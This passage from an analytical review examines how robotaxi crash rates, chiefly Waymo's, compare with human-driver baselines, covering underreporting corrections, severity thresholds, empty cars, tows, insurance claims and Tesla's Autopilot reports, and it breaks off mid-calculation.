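Jang also edited 50 of the accounts to see what would change the model's rating. Adding an injury, an airbag deployment or another clear reason to call the police raised the rating in 94% to 100% of cases. Edits that should have made no difference, such as a different company name, changed it in about 18%. Nobody has run this test on the human coders, who could also have reacted to wording.

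The company accounts had a stronger effect on who appeared to have hit whom. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model correctly classified only 7 of these from the written accounts. This is a reason to be careful with the 91% reduction in rear-ending, because Teoh and colleagues also relied on the accounts to identify the striking vehicle. Still, the direction of the result seems secure. Jang used the recorded points of contact instead and found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

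Jang treats the model's reportable share as a lower bound because the written accounts omit some injuries and airbag deployments. The human coders could catch some of these omissions because they also used the separate airbag field, but they couldn't correct for details the company left out of the form altogether.

The following calculations, based on the study's counts, show how much the coding would have to change to alter the conclusion.

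| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| The same, scaled up to Jang's higher share | 79 | 1.58 | 61% lower |
| "Yes", "maybe" and 16% of the "no" crashes | 113 | 2.26 | 44% lower |
| Enough to match human drivers | 203 | 4.06 | Equal |
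| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The fourth row assumes that police involvement was as common in Waymo's "no" crashes as in "no" crashes across all companies, and that every crash with police involvement belonged in the count. Even then, Waymo's rate is well below the human rate. The difference would disappear only if the coders had misjudged 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed (45%). Disagreements about borderline cases could move the estimate by tens of percentage points, but they are unlikely to push Waymo's rate above the human rate.

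Teoh and colleagues reply to the criticism in similar terms. They point out that they counted every "maybe" against Waymo and assumed nothing about which crashes human drivers had failed to report. They also note that studies using other methods reached consistent results, and that they mainly wanted to find ways to improve the data, not to devise the strongest possible analysis.

The agreement with other studies is valuable where the methods are independent, but several of those studies come from Waymo and draw on the same company filings. Insurance claims are a better check because the other party files the claim and has a reason to do so. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes an early comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. The driverless cars had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the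 3.26 for human drivers. However, Waymo took part in the study, and the human mileage was an estimate.

IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and that the data system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Early studies of test fleets

Researchers had been getting opposite answers from the same kind of data for a decade. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2015) found 11 crashes in about 1.2 million autonomous miles, almost all of them driven by Google's cars. The rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles was nearly five times the national rate of 1.9, which counted only police-reported crashes. A year later, Blanco and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared 11 Google crashes,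 almost certainly the same ones, with crashes of every severity recorded by instrumented cars with human drivers. By that measure, Google's cars crashed less than half as often as people.

Goodall's review also covers studies by Dixit and colleagues (2016), Favarò and colleagues (2017), and Teoh and Kidd (2017).

| Study | Automated crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | What the study counted |
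|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak | 9.1 | 1.9 | All automated crashes, police-reported human ones |
| Dixit and colleagues | 21.2 | 0.5 | All automated crashes, highway patrol records for humans |
| Blanco and colleagues | 8.8 | 20.2 | All crashes on both sides |
| Favarò and colleagues | 23.8 | 2.0 | All automated crashes, reported human ones |
| Teoh and Kidd | 2.2 | 6.1 | Police-reportable automated crashes, police-reported human ones |

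The three studies in this table that made automated cars look worse than human drivers used a lower reporting threshold for the cars. The two that used similar thresholds made the cars look better, but their fleets were too small for the results to be conclusive. Blanco and colleagues' confidence interval for Google's cars ran from 2.6 to 22.8 crashes per million miles, which overlaps the human range.

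Schoettle and Sivak adjusted the human crash rate for unreported crashes, which raised it to 4.1, and then said they couldn't rule out that the automated cars had the lower true rate. They also noted that the automated cars were not at fault in any of the 11 crashes. VTTI, the Virginia Tech institute where Blanco and colleagues worked, called a simple comparison with published crash rates "problematic".

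In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) made the most extreme claim, that automated vehicles were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers in accidents per mile. Their data included 42 accidents over 1.1 million miles of testing in California, or about 38 per million miles. That is 20 times the national police-reported rate that Schoettle and Sivak used, so the upper end of the range must come from a narrower comparison, presumably of individual companies that had driven very little. Even the lower end compares two different kinds of event, because California's form has no minimum amount of damage.

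These test fleets also had human supervisors who could intervene, and who may have prevented some crashes that the system would otherwise have had. In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) calculated 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, against about 4.4 for American passenger cars. They warned that these rates did not measure the automation's true safety.

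Comparisons with human drivers also reached opposite conclusions about Cruise's cars once they were operating without drivers. Cruise compared its first million miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco and announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions. Chen and Shladover compared driverless Cruise cars with Uber drivers in the same city, using crashes that Uber had reported to the state, and found that Cruise had the higher crash rate. Waymo's crash rate was lower than Uber's, but Chen and Shladover considered both robotaxi samples too small to be conclusive.

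Cruise's baseline came from ride-hail cars tracked by researchers, who put the human rate at one crash every 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million miles. That is 27 times the police-reported rate for the San Francisco area in the study by Teoh and colleagues. Minor contacts that nobody reports could explain most of the gap, but Chen and Shladover also suspected that the estimate was too high. It combined two data sets and may have counted some crashes twice, and the rate chosen for the whole city was higher than the one the researchers were most confident in for a smaller area.

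## How many human crashes are never reported, and can the count be corrected?

Teoh and colleagues made the robotaxi and human crash counts more comparable by leaving out robotaxi crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. An analyst can instead keep every robotaxi crash and add the human crashes missing from police files. This requires an estimate of how many crashes people never report, and the estimates differ widely.

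### Household surveys

The simplest way to estimate how many crashes go unreported is to ask people. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) screened 32,734 people in 2009 and 2010 and recorded 2,299 crashes that had happened in the previous 12 months. After weighting, 35.6% of the damage-only crashes and 15.4% of the injury crashes had not been reported to the police.

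These shares are probably too low. For an earlier survey, published in 1981, researchers searched for police reports of the crashes that respondents described. They found almost none for the crashes that respondents called unreported, but they also found none for about half of the crashes that respondents said had been reported. Some of those reports may have been lost in the filing systems. The newer survey didn't check police files.

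### The usual US estimates

Most robotaxi studies that correct for missing crashes use *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). It estimates that 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes are missing from police records, or about 7.5 million of the 14.2 million crashes in 2019. The share of injured people missing from the records falls from 34% for minor injuries to 6% for serious ones, and the report assumes that no fatal crashes are missing.

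The damage-only share is much higher than in the telephone survey, partly because the survey asked whether the police had been told, whereas Blincoe and colleagues estimate how many crashes lack a police report. Officers who are told about a crash may not write a report if they decide that the damage is below the state's threshold. Goodall, citing the 2015 edition of the report, says that drivers reported a further 24% of damage-only crashes, but these never entered a database. Adding this to the survey's 35.6% gives almost 60%.

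The 60% therefore includes both crashes that didn't have to be reported and crashes that should have been reported but weren't. It is also a national average, and reporting thresholds differ by state. Some states set a minimum amount of damage, as high as $3,000 in Vermont, while Pennsylvania requires a towed vehicle.

The evidence is also old. Blincoe and colleagues took the damage-only share from the 2015 edition, which combined the telephone survey with insurance records showing more damaged vehicles than the survey had found. They revised the injury share because the survey had collected details only about the respondent's own injuries. To include other people hurt in the same vehicle, they scaled up the unreported injuries by 1.51.

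### Matching police and hospital records

Hospital records don't depend on a driver remembering a crash or admitting to it. Researchers can match injured patients to police reports and count the patients who have no match. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, summarise several of these studies:

- In New Zealand, police recorded fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants who were admitted to hospital after a crash.
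- In Queensland, about two-thirds of road-crash injuries had no matching police record.
- In France, police recorded 37.7% of 59,714 casualties in a linkage study. A later correction based on a casualty registry raised the national police count by a factor of 3.4.

More recent French figures show a similar gap. *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* puts admissions at about 100,000 a year between 2010 and 2017, compared with police figures of 26,000 to 30,000.

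An analyst can't simply replace the American 32% with these shares, because they count injured people rather than crashes, and some include accidents that have little to do with cars. For example, the Rhône area registry described in *The burden of road traffic accidents in a French Departement* includes injuries involving roller skates and skateboards. The New Zealand result is a closer comparison because it covers only vehicle occupants, and it suggests that police can miss many people hurt badly enough to stay in hospital.

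Police records also appear incomplete in San Francisco, one of the main robotaxi cities. According to Scanlon and colleagues, the city's health department found no police report for 39% of vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists whom hospitals recorded as severely injured in motor vehicle crashes. Any visit to a trauma centre counted as a severe injury. Some police reports may also exist but not have been matched to the hospital records, and Rafe and Das cite a review of 54 linkage studies in which match rates varied widely. Even so, these studies suggest that 32% is more likely to be too low than too high for injury crashes.

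### Estimating what two lists both missed

Matching shows what the police missed among hospital patients, but some crashes appear on neither list. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

In the telephone survey, for example, respondents said that the police knew of 642 of every 1,000 damage-only crashes, insurers knew of 788, and both knew of 584. The police therefore knew of 74% of the crashes on the insurers' list. If they also knew of 74% of all crashes, the total would be 642 ÷ 0.74, or about 866. The two lists contain 846 different crashes between them, so the formula implies that only 20 crashes were on neither list.

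But respondents also described 153 crashes that they had reported to nobody. The formula misses most of them because it assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a crash known to insurers is no more likely than any other to be known to the police. In the survey, the police knew of 74% of the crashes reported to insurers but only 27% of the others. Drivers tend to call both when the car is badly damaged and may call neither about a scratch. The method also assumes that every crash is equally likely to get onto a given list, which is untrue because severe crashes are more likely to be reported. Rafe and Das name these as the two assumptions that fail most often.

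When lists overlap in this way, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, but it can still be far above the recorded count. In Malawi, police files gave 0.075 road deaths per 1,000 person-years and hospital files gave 0.051, while the capture-recapture estimates in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* ranged from 0.192 to 0.209. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, a study of Bamako in Mali, notes that police files in rich countries are often close to complete for road deaths. This supports leaving the American fatal crash rate uncorrected.

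### Correcting the human rate

Scanlon and colleagues divide the police-reported rate by the share of crashes reported, separately for each level of severity. If 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.4. Using the unrounded shares, they multiply damage-only crashes by 2.48 and injury crashes by 1.47, and do not adjust fatal crashes. This raises the national rate for passenger vehicles, which mostly covers ordinary streets, from 4.10 to 8.94 crash involvements per million miles.

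On its public safety page, which draws on research by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for unreported ones. Without this correction, its reported 81% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for police-reported crashes or airbag deployments.

The same method can be applied to the human rate of 4.06 per million miles from the study by Teoh and colleagues.

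| Severity | Police-reported rate | Assumed share missing | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 2.35 | 60% | 5.88 |
| Injury | 1.49 | 32% | 2.19 |
| Fatal | 0.02 | None | 0.02 |
| Unknown | 0.20 | Not corrected | 0.20 |
| Total | 4.06 | | 8.29 |

Waymo's raw driverless rate of 7.45 is 83% above the uncorrected human rate but 10% below the corrected one. Leaving the unknown group uncorrected slightly favours human drivers, because some of those crashes presumably belong in the damage-only group.

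The corrected human rate should be compared only with the raw robotaxi count. Comparing it with the 64 police-reportable crashes would make Waymo look 85% safer, but that comparison would adjust for unreported crashes twice, because the reasonable-person test already allows for them.

### How much the result depends on the assumed shares

The 10% advantage isn't secure. The table below keeps Waymo's rate at 7.45 and changes only the assumptions about human reporting.

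| Damage-only crashes missing | Injury crashes missing | Corrected human rate | Waymo's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| 35.6% (telephone survey) | 15.4% | 5.63 | 32% higher |
| 50% | 32% | 7.11 | 5% higher |
| 60% (Blincoe and colleagues, rounded) | 32% | 8.29 | 10% lower |
| 70% | 32% | 10.24 | 27% lower |
| 84% (instrumented cars) | 32% | 17.10 | 56% lower |

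If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the two rates are equal when about 53% of damage-only crashes also go unreported. Nobody knows the national damage-only share well enough to say with confidence whether it is above or below 53%, and the shares in Phoenix and San Francisco are even less certain. One answer on Waymo's safety page gives the damage-only figure as 69.7%, apparently a typo for 59.7%. Using 69.7% would raise the company's apparent advantage from 10% to 27%.

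The share of injury crashes that go unreported matters less. If two-thirds of them were missing, as the Queensland study might suggest, Waymo's rate would be 29% lower than the human rate instead of 10% lower. Chance matters even less, since with 372 crashes the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 6.7 to 8.2, while the human estimates run from 5.6 to 17.1.

A national correction can also make comparisons between cities less accurate. It multiplies the crashes that police recorded, so it adds few crashes in cities where police record few. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers had about 3.3 police-reported crashes without a recorded injury per million miles in Phoenix and 1.1 in San Francisco. Multiplying both rates by 2.5 widens the gap from 2.2 to more than 5, although much of the original gap may come from San Francisco police not writing reports.

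Scanlon and colleagues point out that California's state data also omit some crashes that police recorded. Police agencies must send the state their injury reports but not their damage-only reports, and some send only some of their damage-only reports or none. Damage-only crashes made up 33% of recorded crashes in San Francisco, 52% in Los Angeles and 72% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. With the paper's standard correction, San Francisco's human crash rate is higher than Maricopa's, at 10.5 against 9.4 per million miles. With the 84% unreported share from instrumented cars, San Francisco's rate is lower, at 17.6 against 21.0.

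### Are the missing human crashes similar to the robotaxis' minor ones?

Even if the estimated number of unreported human crashes were correct, those crashes might differ in kind from the ones robotaxis report. A robotaxi's sensors can detect contact that a human driver would barely notice and would have forgotten by the time a survey interviewer called.

In about 45% of the crashes Waymo reported under the Standing General Order, the impact changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mile an hour. The share ranged from 42% in Phoenix to 51% in Austin. These figures cover collisions between vehicles and single-vehicle crashes, but not crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo says such impacts usually leave a dent or scratch at most, and that it can't yet estimate a human benchmark for them with confidence.

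The telephone survey suggests that the missing human crashes are generally more severe than this. The median repair cost was $723 for unreported damage-only crashes and $1,784 for reported ones, and a quarter of the unreported ones cost more than $1,700. The survey covered crashes that damaged the respondent's vehicle, so a harmless tap at a traffic light would not have counted.

If so, the corrected human rate still leaves out many of the slightest contacts, and the 10% figure understates Waymo's advantage. Removing 45% of Waymo's crashes lowers its rate from 7.45 to roughly 4.1. Waymo's rate would then be about 51% lower than the human rate if none of the human crashes in the corrected total were that slight, and still 10% lower if 45% of them were. The real difference is probably between the two, provided that the 60% and 32% are right. The 45% comes from a longer period than the 372 crashes,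 so it may not fit them exactly.

The correction adds too many human crashes if many of the unreported ones are parking-lot bumps. The telephone survey asked whether crashes had happened on public roads, in driveways or in parking lots, while Teoh and colleagues excluded robotaxi crashes off public roads.

### Cars that record their own crashes

Instrumented cars avoid some of these problems because they record contacts whether or not the driver reports them. The largest American study of this kind, SHRP 2, put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers between 2012 and 2014 and covered about 34 million miles. Goodall gives the rates per million miles that Blanco and colleagues calculated from its data.

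| Crashes counted | All participants | Adjusted for drivers' ages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| Police-reportable | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Police-reported | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The age adjustment is necessary because people aged 16 to 24 were 37% of the participants but only 12% of licensed drivers. The adjusted crash rate for the same drivers is either 20.2 or 0.9, a 22-fold difference, depending on what counts as a crash. Waymo's rate of 7.45 is 63% below the higher rate and more than eight times the lower one.

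Only about one in six police-reportable crashes in this study led to a police report, which is consistent with the 84% underreporting rate that Scanlon and colleagues use in their alternative correction. Scanlon and colleagues caution that the study's researchers judged from video and sensor data whether a crash had caused more than $1,500 of damage, and relied on participants to say whether anyone had filed a police report. They also note that none of the driving took place in the robotaxi cities they examined. They conclude that the errors could make the estimate too high or too low by an unknown amount.

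In the smaller 100-Car study, the unreported share depended heavily on what counted as a crash. The study recorded 109 drivers around Washington, DC, for about 2 million miles and found 82 crashes, of which 67 (82%) went unreported. But 49 of the 82 were low-force events such as hitting a kerb or running over a small animal, and NHTSA considers nearly all of these too slight for a police report. Without them, 18 of the remaining 33 crashes (55%) went unreported. That is close to both the estimate by Blincoe and colleagues and the 53% at which the conclusion about Waymo changes. With so few crashes, the true share could be from under 40% to about 70%.

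The only San Francisco benchmark based on instrumented cars is the ride-hail rate of 65 crashes per million miles that Cruise used. That rate is about four to six times the corrected rates that Scanlon and colleagues calculated for the city. The ride-hail study identified crashes from a mixture of sensor readings and insurance claims without a clear minimum severity, so Scanlon and colleagues couldn't tell whether their corrections were too small or the study had counted more minor events.

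Instrumented cars may also miss the faintest contacts. In SHRP 2, researchers found crashes by looking for unusual motion or button presses by the driver, and an impact that changes a car's speed by less than 1 mile an hour might cause neither. A reliable human baseline for those contacts would need ordinary drivers in cars with sensors as capable as a robotaxi's, and both groups would need the same rule for what counts as damage. Scanlon and colleagues call their benchmark for crashes with any damage arguably the most uncertain they produced, and recommend using more severe crashes instead.

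## Does counting only severe crashes make the comparison fair?

Raising the threshold for both human drivers and robotaxis avoids much of the guesswork about unreported crashes. If an analyst counts only crashes that set off an airbag or seriously hurt someone, fewer human cases should be missing, and the robotaxis' scrapes and taps drop out without case-by-case judgment. The *RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon and colleagues, recommends this kind of selection and also suggests a minimum change in a vehicle's speed during the crash. Event recorders that meet the federal standard save data once that change reaches 5 miles an hour, whether or not the driver reports anything, but researchers have only begun to build human baselines from these data.

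*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) shows why a higher threshold helps. The paper, written entirely by Waymo employees, covers the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. For crashes with any damage, Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark in three comparisons and not significantly different in three others. The results were clearer for more serious crashes. Per million miles, Waymo had 2.1 police-reported crashes, 55% below the human rate of 4.68, and 0.6 injury crashes, 80% below the human rate of 2.80.

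### Waymo's latest figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. They split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Both studies appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo now applies the same methods to the figures on its safety page, which it updates as new federal crash data come out.

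| Data through | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Airbag crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | Not given | Not given | 80% fewer |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% fewer | 83% fewer | 82% fewer |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% fewer | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo produced every figure in this table, but it publishes its mileage by area and the federal report number of each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

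The reductions vary widely by type of crash. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers over the same distance. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the smaller sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo car was usually in front, so better driving by Waymo may do less to prevent these crashes.

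The airbag figure also depends on whose airbags count. The 82% reduction covers crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. If only the Waymo car's own airbags count, the reduction is 95%. In crashes where any airbag deploys, human drivers' own airbags deploy about two-thirds of the time, and Waymo's about one-sixth. Rear-end crashes are probably part of the reason, since being hit from behind seldom sets off a car's front airbags. Waymo gives the 82% figure more prominence, which is the better choice because that figure includes harm to people in other cars.

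### How complete are the records of severe crashes?

Waymo corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes, but not the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, and Waymo thinks human data are probably less complete than its own. The San Francisco hospital records described by Scanlon and colleagues suggest that some severe injuries are also missing from police files. If so, the airbag and serious-injury comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

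The serious-injury comparison has another difference that could favour Waymo. The human count includes every crash in which police recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury. For its own cars, Waymo requests the police report only if it described the injury as serious or fatal in its federal filing, and counts the crash only if the police report confirms that severity. A crash that Waymo filed as "moderate" but an officer recorded as incapacitating would therefore be missing from Waymo's count. If Waymo can't get a police report before publication, it marks the case "unknown", so recent figures may change.

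The 95% reduction is based on only about 3 crashes, against an expected 58, so three missing crashes would lower the estimate to about 90%. The figures in the March release imply the same 3 crashes, so the estimate rose from 94% to 95% because another 50 million miles of driving added no crashes to the count. Allowing only for chance, a standard calculation puts the true reduction between 85% and 99%.

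Definitions of "injury" also differ. Waymo counts any crash in which someone allegedly suffered even a minor injury, and its latest rate is 0.67 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a lower rate, 0.28 per million miles up to 2024, partly because their reasonable-person test excluded some slight injuries. They also kept 7 crashes with injuries of unknown severity in a separate category.

### How much the human baseline matters

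Counting only severe crashes still leaves open which human drivers belong in the comparison. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the human injury rates Waymo uses are almost the same as those of Teoh and colleagues once the correction for unreported crashes is removed, but in San Francisco the difference is very large. The table compares Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, with four human rates.

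| Human baseline for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area, police-reported (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.27 | 47% lower |
| San Francisco County, police-reported (Kusano and colleagues) | 3.98 | 83% lower |
| San Francisco County, corrected for unreported crashes (Kusano and colleagues) | 5.82 | 88% lower |
| Corrected and weighted by where Waymo drives (Waymo) | 6.71 | 90% lower |

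The comparison in the first row is unfair to Waymo. The row's count includes slight injuries that Teoh and colleagues would have excluded, and the urban area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars seldom drove during their study. A county baseline matches the early service more closely, but it depends on an estimate of how far people drive on the county's ordinary streets. Teoh and colleagues avoided county mileage because separating out the freeways requires further assumptions.

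The two sets of figures together imply that in 2022 San Francisco County had about 30% of the urban area's injury-crash involvements on about 10% of its miles. The city's dense streets could be that much more dangerous, or the mileage estimate could be too low. Some of the difference must also come from Kusano and colleagues including only passenger vehicles.

San Francisco strongly influences Waymo's overall result because it accounts for 30% of the company's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Replacing San Francisco's baseline with the urban-area rate, corrected for unreported crashes in the same way, would reduce the overall advantage from 82% to about 71%. Removing that correction from every city as well would reduce it to about 57%. Waymo's advantage remains large even under these deliberately harsh assumptions.

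### The cost in precision

Severe crashes are rare, so a higher severity threshold leaves fewer crashes to count. A count of 64 typically varies by about 13% due to chance, and a count of 14 by about 27%. The results of Teoh and colleagues show this effect.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

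The injury result looks better for Waymo but is less precise. The upper end of its interval is nearly three times the lower end, compared with 1.6 times for all police-reportable crashes. The 7 crashes with injuries of unknown severity add to the uncertainty. Including such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, along with the human fatal crashes, lowers the reduction from 81% to 75%.

More driving reduces the statistical uncertainty that comes from counting only severe crashes. Waymo's latest percentages imply about 183 injury crashes and 80 airbag crashes, enough that chance is no longer the main source of doubt about either overall result. Chance still matters for results on serious injuries, single cities and companies with smaller fleets.

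Deaths would be the most completely recorded outcome, but Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for them because it considers its mileage too low. At the human rate found by Teoh and colleagues, 271.3 million miles would produce about 6 fatal crash involvements. A fleet with the same rate would have 3 or fewer about 15% of the time, so even half the expected count would be weak evidence that the fleet's rate is lower than that of human drivers.

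Injury results can't simply stand in for results on deaths. Scanlon and colleagues warn that the factors behind minor crashes aren't necessarily the ones behind severe crashes. To study fatal crashes, Waymo has simulated how its system would have behaved in reconstructed ones from Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can cover events too rare to observe, but its results depend on how accurately it represents the cars and the people around them.

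### Empty cars

Injury is a less reliable measure of a crash's severity when the car may be empty. A car with a human driver always has at least one person who can be hurt, while a robotaxi often travels empty between passengers. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty in 31. Of those 31 crashes, 25 (81%) caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 (55%) in which the Waymo car had someone inside.

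If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' did, about 29 crashes would have involved a known or possible injury instead of 21. Waymo's advantage on that measure would then fall from 75% to about 66%, close to the 68% for all police-reportable crashes. This is a rough estimate that assumes the two groups of crashes were otherwise alike.

Jang found a similar effect in 167 crashes of driverless robotaxis from several companies, selected because they involved an evident injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similarly selected crashes among human drivers. When the robotaxi was occupied, the share was 44%. Counting only occupied robotaxis shrinks the gap with human drivers from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so Jang attributes about 42% of the gap to empty cars. These figures measure how often a crash causes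 injury, not how often the cars crash. Jang notes that trips with passengers may differ from empty trips in route, time of day and speed.

Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. It takes the similar reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes as a sign that empty cars don't explain the result. The argument is stronger than Waymo presents it, because the injury reduction includes a correction for unreported human crashes and the airbag reduction doesn't. Without that correction, the injury reduction would be about 74%, smaller than the 82% for airbag crashes. If empty cars accounted for most of Waymo's apparent advantage, the injury reduction should be the larger of the two.

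Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone judging how well the system drives should adjust, because an empty car avoids injuries to occupants without being driven any better. For someone estimating injuries on a city's streets, having fewer people exposed is a real benefit per mile, though Teoh and colleagues point out that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse it. Based on Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive more than about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Miles that don't replace any human driving add some risk.

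An injury rate per mile with passengers would help separate these effects, but neither Waymo nor the human data provides that mileage.

### Tow trucks

Operators tow even slightly damaged robotaxis if they can't resume driving themselves, so towing is a less objective sign of damage than it looks. Scanlon and colleagues add that a company's policy on recovering its cars can affect how often it tows them.

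The choice of tow rule greatly changes how many crashes count as severe. Jang applied three versions of a severity threshold to 2,450 automated-vehicle incidents. All three versions counted every crash with an evident injury or an airbag deployment as severe.

| Tows that also count | Incidents above the threshold | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Any vehicle | 1,052 | 43% |
| Only the other party's vehicle | 384 | 16% |
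| None | 319 | 13% |

Counting every tow, rather than only tows of the other party's vehicle, nearly triples the number of robotaxi crashes classed as severe. The added crashes include low-speed reversing bumps. In the 2021–2024 data that Jang compared with human crashes, every driverless reversing crash above the threshold was included only because the automated car was towed. An analyst who uses towing should therefore count only tows of the other party's vehicle, in both the robotaxi and human data.

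### Insurance claims

Insurance data use a different threshold, since a crash counts only if someone asks for compensation. The studies of Waymo's claims use third-party liability claims, in which another person seeks payment from the driver's or operator's insurer. Waymo can't remove such a claim from the count by describing the crash as minor.

Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers insured in the same postal areas. Their first study, over 3.8 million miles, found the 76% reduction in property damage claims described earlier and no bodily injury claims against Waymo. Their second, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), covered 25.3 million miles and added a second baseline of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous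 Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) repeats the results.

| Human baseline | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of newer cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo's cars are new and have modern safety equipment, while the average car on the road is much older. The second baseline accounts for this difference, which police-reported comparisons mostly don't. Newer cars had fewer claims, but that explains little of Waymo's advantage.

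These reductions are larger than the 68% found by Teoh and colleagues, probably in part because liability claims depend on who was responsible. When another driver rear-ends a stationary robotaxi, that driver usually cannot win a claim against Waymo, but the crash still counts as a Waymo crash in the police-reportable comparison.

Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.20 per million miles. If each police-reported human crash had exactly one main contributor, human drivers would be the main contributor in about 2.2 crashes per million miles. By this rough estimate, Waymo's rate would be about 91% lower, close to the insurance result.

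Claims have their own reporting problems. Two people who scrape bumpers may settle in cash, which they can't do with an empty robotaxi, and some people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. Both would raise Waymo's count relative to the human one. But a company could also compensate someone directly without the payment appearing in the claims data. Another weakness is the first study's estimate of human mileage, which Chen and Shladover criticised. Access is the biggest limitation for other researchers, because insurers don't publish individual claims the way NHTSA publishes crash filings.

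### Tesla's own threshold

In its safety reports, Tesla chose the severity threshold and controlled both sides of the comparison. The reports began in 2018 and gave the average miles between crashes for its cars with and without Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system that a human driver has to supervise.

Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said happened in nearly any crash at about 12 miles an hour or more. It also attributed a crash to Autopilot if the system had switched off less than five seconds before impact. The severity threshold is sensible in principle, and the same cars record both sides of the comparison. But Tesla didn't publish the number of crashes or miles driven, so nobody outside the company could calculate a confidence interval or check the rates.

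*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the reports for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. However, people used the two modes on different roads. In a study of instrumented cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles an hour or more, compared with 30% of manual miles.

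Goodall treated those roads as freeways and adjusted both rates to the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads. He used SHRP 2, the large study of instrumented cars, in which drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. For the first quarter of 2021, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Tesla reported 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. If the rate off freeways is 2.01 times the freeway rate, this average implies 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere.
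2. With the national mix of roads, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.
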